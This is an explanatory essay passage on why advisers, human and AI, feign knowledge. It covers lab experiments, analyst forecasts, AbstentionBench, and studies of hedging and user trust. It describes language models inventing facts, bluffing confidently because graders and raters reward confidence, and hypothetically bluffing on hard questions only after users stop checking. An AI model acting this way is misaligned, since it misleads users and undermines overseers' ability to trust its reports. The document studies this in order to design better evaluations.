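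These results are encouraging about adults, but the questions were easy to classify, since anyone can see that nobody has counted every leaf in a national park. Few people can tell whether sales data are good enough to estimate demand, and those who can are less likely to need a consultant. Kominsky and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that laypeople often learn from experts what is knowable, which doesn't help much when they are judging those experts.

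The experts who admitted ignorance also gave a reason, and Kominsky and colleagues would be surprised if a bare "I don't know" ever made someone look like an expert. But if the reason alone improved an expert's standing, bad experts would learn to give it too. Backus and Little show that there is no equilibrium in which good experts say "I don't know because nobody can" and bad ones say "I don't know because I'm incompetent". The reason is therefore useful only to a listener who can check it, now or later.

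*Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, a related study, points out that a choice between two people also can't show whether participants favoured the hesitant one or just distrusted the overconfident one. This limitation matters more when a user sees only one answer than when an AI is trained on comparisons, because in training the winning answer earns the reward for either reason.

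### Unanswerable questions in AI tests

Answerability is much easier to check on a test than in ordinary conversation, because test designers can deliberately make a question unanswerable by removing a number from a maths problem or asking about an event that never happened. A test that mixes such questions with answerable ones is a form of difficulty validation, while a test with only answerable questions provides only state validation.

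Much as in the theory, the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions affects whether an adviser does better by guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer to an answerable question and 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable one, with no penalties. An adviser has no answer and can't tell which kind of question it faces. If the question is answerable, its guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. When 70 per cent of the questions are answerable, guessing earns 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18 points on average and abstaining earns 0.30. When 90 per cent are answerable, guessing earns about 0.23 and abstaining only 0.10. The two scores are equal at 80 per cent, so including only a few unanswerable questions in a large test won't discourage guessing under this rule. A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions has the opposite fault, because an adviser that refuses everything gets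 full marks.

The best-known test of this kind is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or rely on outdated facts. The researchers tested 20 leading models of the time and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem before answering, reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. It reduced abstention even in maths and science, the subjects reasoning models practise most.

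A likely explanation is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with known answers, since those are the easiest to grade. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for recognising an unsolvable one. This fits the theory, in which the incentive to guess grows with the share of answerable questions, but AbstentionBench wasn't designed to isolate the cause. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) increased abstention, so the models could apparently recognise some of the unanswerable questions they had been answering. But Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the prompt didn't fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

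Later results suggest that reasoning models needn't have this weakness. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from questions about charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. A missing image is about the most obvious reason a question could be unanswerable, so the test is weaker evidence of how models handle questions that look complete but rest on a subtle false premise.

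### Answerable, but not by this model

Tests of this kind measure whether a model recognises the limits of what anyone could know from the information available, not whether it recognises its own limits. DeepSeek-V3 invented Adam Kalai's birthday three times, although the question has an answer. So a model could abstain on every maths problem with a missing number and still make up birthdays.

Applying the basic theory literally would make this worse. In the honest equilibrium with both checks, saying "I don't know" to an answerable question reduces the expert's reputation to 0, just as a wrong answer does. That makes sense when good experts know everything that can be known, but even an excellent language model will know some birthdays and not others. An evaluator who treated every abstention on an answerable question as proof of incompetence would push the model towards inventing dates.

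Backus and Little's continuous version is a better guide here. Experts start with an average reputation of 0.5. If half of all experts could answer a question, one who admits ignorance falls to 0.25, while one who gives a wrong answer falls to 0. If 90% could answer it, admitting ignorance lowers the expert's reputation to 0.05, barely better than being wrong. The evaluator therefore needs to know how hard the question was for advisers of this kind, as well as whether an answer exists.

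For language models, an evaluator can estimate this by putting the same question to several comparable models. If nearly all of them fail, one model's abstention is weak evidence against it. Comparable models probably share many gaps, so this is a poor test of whether a fact can be known at all, but quite a good test of whether a similar model could be expected to know it. The evaluator must also give the models the same tools, since a model that can't recall an obscure birthday may find it in seconds with a web search.

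A model can also bluff about whether a question has an answer. "Nobody knows" is a claim about the world, so a model that says it about a birthday it merely failed to learn is feigning knowledge, just as it would be if it invented a date. Test designers can catch this by including obscure questions that have answers and counting "nobody knows", but not "I don't know", as an error. They also need to update their labels, because a question that was unanswerable when they wrote the test may since have been answered.

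## How well the theory predicts human experts

The mechanics, consultants and regulators in the last few sections were mostly hypothetical. To test the theory on real advisers, researchers have to compare what an adviser privately knew with what the adviser said. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter supplies the information, but very hard elsewhere, so the evidence from working professionals is weaker.

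### Balls inside balls

In Meloso and colleagues' experiment, each ball has an outer shell and a hidden core, and each of these is either blue or orange. The core represents the truth, and the shell is the signal that the adviser (the "reporter") sees. In one urn, the informative one, every shell matches its core. In the other, half the shells are blue and half are orange, whatever the colour of the core. The ball is equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knows which. The reporter names a colour. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns more when this estimate is higher. The evaluator's pay follows a scoring rule that makes an honest estimate the best choice.

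Each urn holds ten balls, of which either six or eight have blue cores. These proportions match the priors in the factory example, where honesty could be an equilibrium at 60 per cent but not at 80. An orange shell is the awkward signal because blue cores are more common. Before seeing the shell, reporters chose either to report its colour or to say "blue" whatever it was. They could not say "orange" about a blue shell.

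The main version had 94 participants at Bocconi University, who kept the same role for 64 rounds and had a random partner in each. Reporters earned about €36 on average and evaluators about €40 for two and a half hours. In two further versions, a computer played the evaluator. The table shows how often reporters planned to say "blue" regardless, once they had some practice at each prior. The computer rows are calculated from the estimated differences from the human version.

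| Evaluator | Participants | "Blue" regardless, prior 60% | "Blue" regardless, prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94 (half of them reporters) | 51% | 63% |
| Computer that always trusts the report | 47 (all reporters) | 34% | 66% |
| Computer that learns whom to trust | 48 (all reporters) | 53% | 63% |

With human evaluators, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. The 12-point difference is statistically significant but small, given that the theory allows a shift from complete honesty to none. Only 15 per cent of reporters mostly told the truth when the prior was 60 per cent and mostly hid orange shells when it was 80 per cent. Another 41 per cent mostly hid them at both priors, and 30 per cent mostly told the truth at both, although this lost them money at 80 per cent. Meloso and colleagues suggest that this last group dislikes lying.

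More surprisingly, hiding was slightly more common than honesty even at 60 per cent. In experiments on partisan advice, people usually reveal more than theory predicts.

The evaluators' estimates help to explain this. When the prior was 60 per cent, a reporter with an orange shell could expect an average reputation of about 44 per cent from reporting orange and 42 per cent from saying "blue", so honesty helped only slightly. When the prior was 80 per cent, the figures were 35 and 45. Reporters also didn't deserve more trust than they got. At the lower prior they were truthful 49 per cent of the time, less than the four times in seven (57 per cent) needed for honesty to give them a better reputation than lying.

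Evaluators never worked out how reporters behaved. A wrong "blue" is weaker evidence against a reporter who says "blue" regardless than against an honest one. Reporters did this more often when the prior was 80 per cent, so evaluators should have been more forgiving there than at the lower prior. After a wrong "blue", an evaluator who knew the reporters' habits would have rated their reputation at 40 per cent with the lower prior and 44 per cent with the higher one. Evaluators' actual ratings averaged 35 and 30 per cent.

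The most likely reason is that evaluators mistook accuracy for honesty. When eight cores in ten are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is right 80 per cent of the time and so looks truthful. The evaluators' estimates imply that, at this prior, the typical evaluator thought reporters were truthful 65 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 37 per cent. Many of the evaluators who made this mistake handled orange reports, which can't be lies, almost perfectly, so they weren't simply confused about probability.

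The evaluators' mistakes did some good by making it less rewarding to hide an orange shell. If they had understood the reporters and applied Bayes' rule, hiding one at 80 per cent would have gained a reporter about 22 points of reputation. It actually gained about 10, which still made hiding worthwhile.

The computerised evaluators separate trust from inference. The credulous computer applied Bayes' rule correctly but treated every report as true, even if the reporter had lied to it before. Against this computer, hiding fell by about a third at the 60 per cent prior and hardly changed at the 80 per cent prior. Many reporters could therefore find the honest strategy when it was reliably rewarded.

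The learning computer started with no estimate of how honest reporters were and adjusted with experience. Reporters treated it just as they treated people. Their early play at the 60 per cent prior was erratic, with 46 per cent of plans dishonest, so the computer had little basis for trusting them, which gave them little reason to become trustworthy. Honesty may therefore fail in practice even where the theory permits it, because it depends on someone trusting reporters before they have shown they are honest.

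### Claiming to be well informed

Reporters in the nested-ball game could hide evidence but couldn't say how sure they were. Experiments on committees come closer to testing feigned knowledge. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, had 132 students in Zurich play in groups of two committee members and one observer. The members had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. One member in four was well informed and received a ball of the right colour. The others received a ball that was right only 55 per cent of the time, and each member knew their own type. The members announced a colour, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. They earned more if the observer thought them likely to be well informed.

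Most members told each other how good their information was when the observer saw only the group's decision, and almost none of them lied. When the observer could read everything, only half said anything about the quality of their information. Of those who did, 80 per cent claimed to be well informed, and just over half of these claims were false. If everyone had claimed to be well informed regardless of the truth, three quarters of the claims would have been false, so observers were right to partly believe them. The share of members who admitted to poor information fell from 13 per cent in the first ten rounds to 7 per cent in the last ten, as members learned not to admit it.

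The observed groups also made worse decisions when the jar was red, choosing the wrong colour 51 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in secret. They did better when the jar was blue, choosing wrongly 16 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in secret, because a group chose blue whenever its members disagreed. Overall, 33 per cent of observed decisions were wrong, compared with 27 per cent of secret ones.

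The theory was less successful at predicting when members would change their votes. It predicted that an observed member with poor information would never change their vote after announcing a colour, because the change would reveal that they were poorly informed. Yet nearly half changed when their partner announced the other colour and claimed to be well informed. This cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, so perhaps they preferred to get the answer right.

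The theory's second failure was larger. In a third version, the observer saw the votes but not the discussion, and the theory predicted that members would share information as freely as they would in secret. But well-informed members lied to their own partners about their ball 19 per cent of the time, apparently to stand out when the partner voted wrongly. The groups made nearly as many mistakes as those under full observation. The theory has several equilibria, so its prediction depends on which one is chosen. Fehrler and Hughes had chosen the one in which members share the most, but well-informed members do better in equilibria with less sharing.

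In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) measured overclaiming most directly, because they varied the incentive and kept the quality of the evidence the same. Their 282 participants, mostly economics and business students in Rotterdam, either served on two-person committees or evaluated them. Each committee approved or rejected a risky project that would gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member received a signal that had a two-thirds chance of being perfect and was otherwise worthless, but didn't know which kind it was. If the two signals conflicted, at least one had to be worthless. After the decision, each member stated their confidence on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". The evaluators judged the members without knowing whether the decision was right.

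In some sessions, members earned money only from the projects and didn't know that anyone would evaluate them. Of the statements that evaluators saw from these members, 28 per cent were "very confident" and 8 per cent used one of the two doubtful options. When evaluators' opinions also affected members' pay, "very confident" rose to 71 per cent and the doubtful options fell to 3 per cent. The signals were equally reliable in both cases, so better evidence can't explain the rise in confidence.

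Evaluators partly discounted confident statements from members who had a reason to impress them. Compared with an expression of doubt, "very confident" raised evaluators' estimate of a member's ability by 33 points when members had no such reason, and by 22 when they did. In theory, evaluators should have ignored the second group's statements completely, but that would have been a mistake because those statements still carried about half as much information about ability as the first group's.

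In this experiment, concern for reputation led people to overstate their confidence but had much less effect on what committees decided. The theory predicted that committees with conflicting signals would approve more projects to impress evaluators, because approval suggests that the members agreed. These committees approved projects about as often whether or not reputation affected their pay, partly because many were willing to gamble anyway.

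### Does accuracy pay on Wall Street?

These participants were mostly students playing for small sums, whereas professional forecasters have careers at stake. Some economists have doubted that professionals distort their forecasts. In a passage that Meloso and colleagues quote, Michael Keane and David Runkle argued in 1998 that analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy, so their published forecasts can be treated as what they actually expect.

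Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested the first half of that argument with data on 12,336 financial analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They couldn't see salaries, so they counted moves into the ten most prestigious houses as promotions and moves out of them as demotions. They then related these moves to how accurate and how optimistic each analyst had been compared with others who covered the same companies. In an average year, 2.7 per cent of experienced analysts at lesser houses moved up and 7.8 per cent of those at top houses moved down.

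| Analyst's past forecasts | Change in yearly chance of moving up | Change in yearly chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | −1.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Most accurate tenth | +1.1 points | −2.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Most optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | +2.5 points | −3.2 points |

Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but optimism nearly doubled their chance of moving up, probably because optimistic forecasts help a brokerage sell shares and win business from the companies that issue them. Inaccuracy did less damage to the careers of analysts who covered shares that their own brokerage had brought to market. It also did less damage during the boom of 1996 to 2000, although both estimates are imprecise. Hong and Kubik also suggest that optimism mattered more in the boom, but that difference is not statistically significant.

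The market gives analysts a reason to slant their forecasts, but it differs somewhat from the one in the theory of reputational cheap talk. An analyst who talks up shares for an employer is more like the biased stockbroker than like someone who wants to seem well informed. Ke and Yu (2006) propose another motive, with evidence that analysts bias their forecasts to win favour with a company's managers, who have private information to share. The pattern appears in their data whether or not the brokerage has an investment banking business.

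### The missing private signal

None of this shows that optimistic analysts knew their forecasts were too optimistic, because forecast databases don't record what analysts believed. The analysts may have been sincere, and brokerages may like to hire optimists.

A forecaster who publishes 2.5 per cent growth when the consensus is 2 could have reached that number in at least two ways. Their evidence may have pointed to 3, and they honestly averaged it with the consensus. Or it may have pointed to 4, in which case averaging gave them an honest estimate of 3, which they then shaded towards the consensus to look competent.

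A long record can show that a forecaster gives their own evidence too little weight, if growth regularly turns out to be on the same side of the consensus as their forecast but further from it. But the record can't show whether they are concealing their evidence or honestly underrating it. Likewise, a forecaster who regularly strays too far from the consensus may be showing off or may just be overconfident.

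Herding is no easier to establish. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts are more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stay closer to the consensus. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory of copying but is hard to reconcile with Prendergast and Stole's prediction that the young will be bold. However, novices may also stay close to the consensus because they know less and are right to rely on others. Investment newsletters, whose herding John Graham studied in 1999, raise the same problem, since two writers may agree because one copied the other or because both read the same news.

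Even when behaviour clearly changes, the data may not show why. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee changed how it deliberated after it decided to publish records of its meetings. Fehrler and Hughes point out that two teams of economists used the same data on this change to support two different models of career concerns.

### Same forecaster, different audience

Some studies come closer to testing the theory by comparing forecasts made under different incentives. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later employ them. For a possible future employer, an analyst's first forecast of the year is relatively optimistic and the last is relatively pessimistic, which presumably gives the bank an easy target to beat. The same analysts don't do this for banks that are unlikely to hire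 them, so general optimism can't explain the pattern. This is good evidence that analysts distort forecasts to help their careers, but they seem to be trying to please the bank rather than to look clever.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economic forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), he used the year-end forecasts that *Business Week* collected from 118 economists and 15 economic models between 1971 and 1992. With each extra ten years of experience, forecasts of economic growth moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, at a time when growth was often only 2 or 3 per cent.

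Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little as they aged, while the 11 who founded firms under their own names became much bolder, so age itself probably wasn't the cause. Lamont attributes the difference to owners wanting publicity and to people remembering a lucky bold forecast longer than a bad one. However, 11 people is a small sample to base a theory on.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. The Philadelphia survey is anonymous, so a bold forecast brings the forecaster no publicity, whereas *Business Week* printed names next to the forecasts. Together, the two results may therefore support the reputational explanation better than Lamont's alone, unless the surveys attracted different kinds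 of forecaster.

Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed the audience in a similar way. Before 1993, the interest-rate committee published its members' votes but not transcripts of its discussions. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used machine learning to analyse the transcripts. According to Fehrler and Hughes's summary in the 2015 version, transparency made the discussions more scripted and led younger members, who had more of their careers ahead of them, to speak more like the chairman. The difference by age makes career concerns a plausible cause. But nobody can see whether the younger members privately disagreed with the chairman, and scripted contributions may also be better prepared.

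### From people to language models

The theory has predicted the direction of effects better than their size. Its best-supported prediction is that people state more confidence, or claim more expertise, when somebody is judging their ability. Reporters also hid less when the outcome was more uncertain, although this comes from one series of experiments with only two priors. The evidence is mixed on whether experts conform or stand out, which seems to depend on how secure they are and whether the public knows their names. The assumption that evaluators understand the adviser's strategy held up poorly in the nested-ball game and somewhat better for the committees' statements of confidence.

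We can't infer anything about language models from the rates themselves. In the nested-ball game, 30 per cent of reporters mostly told the truth even when it lost them money, but a model may have a stronger or weaker tendency to do so, depending on how its developer trained it.

People and models also learn differently. The students read the rules and adjusted within an afternoon, while some models hardly change how often they abstain when a prompt states a penalty for errors. But training can continue far longer than any experiment with people. At the 80 per cent prior, reporters hid orange shells in 56 per cent of their plans in the first block of 16 rounds and 63 per cent in the second. A model that receives the same reward over many thousands of examples might change much more.

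The evaluators also differ. An automated grader with an answer key and a fixed rule is more like the credulous computer than like a student who wonders whether the reporter is lying. If the comparison holds, such a grader should get fairly honest reports on open questions but still miss contrary evidence when one answer is the obvious favourite. A human rater without an answer key is more like the evaluators in Rotterdam, who rewarded reporters for saying "very confident" even when they had reason to discount it.

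Controlled experiments are easier to run on models than on professionals. A researcher can give a model a document that serves as its private signal, change only what the model is told about its evaluator, and repeat the question thousands of times. Such an experiment would have the control of the nested-ball game but test the adviser that people actually use.

These experiments did not test Backus and Little's main prediction. Before judging the adviser, no evaluator in the nested-ball game or the two committee experiments could check whether a good expert would have known the answer. The students in Zurich who stopped admitting to poor information had no such check to protect them, so we can't tell from their behavior whether one would have made them more honest.

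## Do users reward confidence or accuracy about uncertainty?

The evaluators in Rotterdam had a higher opinion of committee members who called themselves "very confident", but they never learned whether the decisions were right. People treat confidence differently once they can see results. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested two rival hypotheses. According to the confidence heuristic, people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so an adviser gains by sounding sure. The calibration hypothesis is that overconfidence backfires when others discover it.

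In Sah and colleagues' first experiment, accurate advisers benefited from displaying confidence, but confident, inaccurate advisers had low credibility, which supports the calibration hypothesis. However, they also found that people relied on confidence when feedback was unavailable or costly. The costly case matters for AI advisers because users could check many of their answers but don't think it worth the time.

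Elizabeth Tenney and co-authors had reported a similar reversal in 2007, in experiments on witness credibility. An error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than when the witness had been unsure of it. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible.

Under Bayes' rule, bluffing can damage an adviser's reputation if listeners check the answers. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and half are bluffers. When they say they are certain, careful advisers are right 95 per cent of the time and bluffers 60 per cent. A wrong confident answer lowers the probability that the adviser is careful from 50 to 11 per cent, while a right one raises it only to 61 per cent. Listeners who check every answer will therefore, on average, put the probability that a bluffer is careful at 41 per cent after one confident answer. An adviser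 who says "60 per cent sure" and is wrong loses no reputation, provided that both types are right equally often when they say that.

Advisers who expect listeners to remember their mistakes may protect themselves in advance. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns. Leaders sometimes passed up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing to protect their credibility. By contrast, competing for customers made advisers more overconfident in Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore's 2011 experiments on markets for advice.

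### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

People can still accept advice that expresses uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) pointed out that an adviser can be sure of a forecast that is itself uncertain, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who called one outcome "more likely". When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain.

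This result is encouraging for an AI adviser that can put a number on its doubts, although the participants were forecasting events that nobody could be certain about. A model that gives a 30 per cent chance that someone's birthday is 3 July shows that it lacks a fact another adviser could look up, and listeners may well treat that answer like "I'm not sure".

A 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors suggests that wording matters for AI too. 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person wording may therefore protect users best, even though it also does the most harm to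 the adviser's reputation.

### Hedges that help and hedges that don't

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) say Kim's experiment showed no gain in accuracy, although the abstract of Kim's paper reports one. They use their own study to explain why a hedge might help in some cases but not in others.

The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one from a set of 24. The person can't see what the AI picked. The 210 participants took the person's role, read the AI's message and said whether they would accept the move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time.

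Each participant saw one of five versions. One used the original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Another added a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more added hedges to that description. In one of these, the researchers hedged roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, the AI's own stated uncertainty determined where the hedges went. The last version kept the original message but showed the board. The column of right decisions is approximate because it is calculated from the acceptance rates and the AI's accuracy.

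| What participants saw | Accepted right moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) | Right decisions (%) | Average rated chance that the move was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79 | 78 | 43 | 78 |
| Precise description | 79 | 57 | 56 | 67 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 74 | 36 | 67 | 56 |
| Description, hedges where the AI was unsure | 60 | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Original message and the board | 65 | 30 | 68 | 54 |

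With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. They would have done better by rejecting every move, which would have been right 64 per cent of the time. When the messages hedged in the right places, people did as well as those who could see the board.

The researchers placed those hedges using the answer key, which a real adviser would not have. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty instead, about 69 per cent fell on wrong moves. Since about 64 per cent of all moves were wrong, this was little better than hedging at random. When a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 per cent. Overall, people made no better decisions with these hedges than with the description alone.

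The participants couldn't tell useful hedges from useless ones. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at 59 out of 100 with the well-placed hedges, 57 with the others, and 86 with the original messages. An adviser that hedges accurately therefore at first seems no better than one that hedges at random. It also seems worse than one that never hedges, since people rated the average move 78 per cent likely to be right with the original messages and 56 per cent with the best hedges. They were judging moves and not the adviser as a whole, but if a developer used ratings like these as training rewards, training would probably favour the least useful messages.

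Answer length can mislead users in the same way. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the hedges in the puzzle game, that internal confidence evidently carried useful information.

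Users seldom get to react to hedges because models rarely hedge. Kaitlyn Zhou and co-authors observed this in 2024, and also found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. In the puzzle game, three models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of instructions, even though they often picked the wrong piece.

Experts with something at stake do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 24 quiz matches in which 23 expert players teamed up with AI agents and chose when to use them. The players failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.7 per cent of cases, and wrong ones misled them in 1.5 per cent. But when player and AI disagreed, which is when the player needed the AI's reported confidence, it was hardly better than chance at indicating whether the AI was right.

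### Learning to discount an overconfident AI

Feedback can teach users how to interpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, with a confidence score. They said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy over 50 rounds.

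The AI was right half the time in all four versions. In one, its reported confidence was a fair guide to whether it was right. In another, it was overconfident, so users did best to believe it only when it reported confidence above about 75 per cent. In the third, it was underconfident, so users did best to believe it from about 25 per cent upwards. In the fourth, it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

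| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 (%) | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair guide | 62 | 86 |
| Overconfident | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 42 | 69 |

People accepted 62 per cent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but only 19 per cent in the last ten. By then they judged its answers as well as those of the AI whose confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. Overconfidence therefore had no long-run advantage, at least with users who received feedback every time.

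Most people can learn that an adviser exaggerates, but many don't learn when its confidence is reversed, so that it is most often wrong when it sounds surest. In the version with reversed confidence, 44 per cent of people failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the others.

The experiment made learning easy because feedback was instant and free, and because the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's confidence in the puzzle game was a much poorer guide to whether it was right. A user can learn to always subtract 20 points from an AI's stated confidence, but that won't help them tell which answers are right if the confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

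### How trust falls and recovers

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple rule. A user has a baseline level of trust, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the AI is right). After each answer, the baseline changes by

learning rate × (outcome − expected accuracy),

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The full model also updates how much weight the user gives to the stated confidence, and lets people learn at different rates from right and wrong answers.

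This example assumes that the two rates are equal and ignores the changing weight. If a user thought an answer was 90 per cent likely to be right and it was wrong, the difference is −0.9. A right answer would have given only +0.1, so it takes about nine right answers to offset the error. If the user had expected only 60 per cent accuracy, the error would give −0.6 and each right answer +0.4, so two right answers would more than make up for it. An adviser that delivers 60 per cent accuracy therefore loses more trust with each visible mistake if it has led people to expect 90 per cent.

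Earlier experiments had also found that a few confident mistakes could damage trust, which was then slow to recover. A well-calibrated user should regain trust slowly, since in the example the user's trust stays at 90 per cent only if the adviser is right nine times in ten.

Outside the laboratory, people generally seem to keep trusting language models after mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked 192 users about their experiences and found no general loss of trust after hallucinations. Instead, people adjusted their trust to the task. Many limited their use of language models for academic or professional work, and they checked more when they thought a mistake would be serious. These are self-reports, though, and people who had lost all trust in the models may have stopped using them and so been less likely to take part.

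*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can also fail: the user's stated belief about the AI doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes but the user relies on the AI as much as before. The last matters most for reputation, because a user who calls a chatbot unreliable in a survey but keeps asking it questions has not reduced its use. Early impressions may also anchor later ones, so a run of good answers at the start could protect a chatbot from the effects of later bluffs.

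A survey of how much people trust an AI can't show whether they reward honesty. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises measuring trust as a single overall rating, because trust is well calibrated only if it matches what the system can do in each case.

### Checking one answer in ten

Real users rarely get feedback on every answer. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 participants said after a short trial that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. As AI makes fewer errors, checking is less likely to find any, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking altogether.

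Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, all in a confident tone, and 20 are wrong. The user has a one in ten chance of checking each answer. On average, the user finds 2 of the errors and the other 18 go unpunished. The user has a 12 per cent chance of finding none. If the user checks hastily and misses half of the errors in the checked answers, an average of 19 go unpunished.

The punishment for the errors that do come to light would have to be very large to make up for this. Say that a confident answer earns the adviser 1 point of goodwill unless the user catches it being wrong, in which case it loses L points. A hedge earns 0. If the user checks a share c of answers and the adviser's guess has probability p of being right, bluffing pays whenever

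c × (1 − p) × (1 + L) < 1.

When a guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a user who checks every answer can deter bluffing with a loss of just over 0.4 points, but a user who checks one answer in ten needs a loss of more than 13 points.

The number of errors a user finds also depends on which answers they check. A second adviser might have the same knowledge but hedge on 30 of its 100 answers, including 18 of the 20 that are wrong. A sensible user with time for ten checks would spend them all on hedged answers and find about 6 errors, while ten random checks of the first adviser's answers would find about 2. If the user only counts errors, the honest adviser looks three times as bad as the bluffer, because its hedges led the user to check the answers most likely to be wrong.

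That user could correct this by considering how confident the adviser was when it made each error. Only 2 of the honest adviser's 70 confident answers are wrong, so ten checks on those would find about 0.3 errors, compared with 2 for the bluffer. Checking hedged answers is the best way to avoid acting on a mistake, but only checks on confident answers can discourage bluffing, so a user who wants both has to spend some time checking answers that seem fine.

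*"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (2026), a blog post, argues that students who check an AI's work mostly find nothing wrong and so learn to trust it. That trust is reasonable if the checks are good. If an adviser's error rate is equally likely to be 2 or 20 per cent, ten checks that find no errors should raise the chance that it is 2 per cent from 50 to 88 per cent. If the checks miss half of the errors, the chance should rise only to 72 per cent, and a student who doesn't know how much the checks miss will trust the adviser too much.

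Occasional checking can still work in theory. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models users who deal repeatedly with AI developers. One type of user checks every time until the developer has behaved well for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally. If that takes 10 rounds out of 100 and the user then checks one time in ten, the user makes 19 checks instead of 100. In the model, AI becomes both safe and widely used when the penalties for unsafe behaviour exceed the extra cost of safety and users have the resources to check at least occasionally.

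The result is less reassuring about bluffing than it seems, because each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe. A user who checks the first round therefore learns which kind they face. An adviser that answers easy questions well but bluffs on hard ones could pass all ten early checks and start bluffing only after the user has relaxed.

### Giving users a reason to check

Most proposals change the adviser's rewards, but some researchers want to reward users for checking its answers, since checking takes effort. A position paper by Doula and co-authors at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes a pilot with 180 people in which feedback on each item and a scoring rule for users increased verification.

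A scoring rule can encourage users to check answers by rewarding them for knowing which ones are right. Under the common quadratic rule, a user states the probability that an answer is right and loses the square of the error. Someone who honestly says 80 per cent loses 0.16 points on average, while someone who has checked thoroughly loses nothing, so checking saves 0.16 points. At 95 per cent, it saves less than 0.05. The incentive is therefore weakest for the answers that users trust most, which include an adviser's most convincing bluffs. Feedback on each item helps because it reaches users who would not have checked for themselves.

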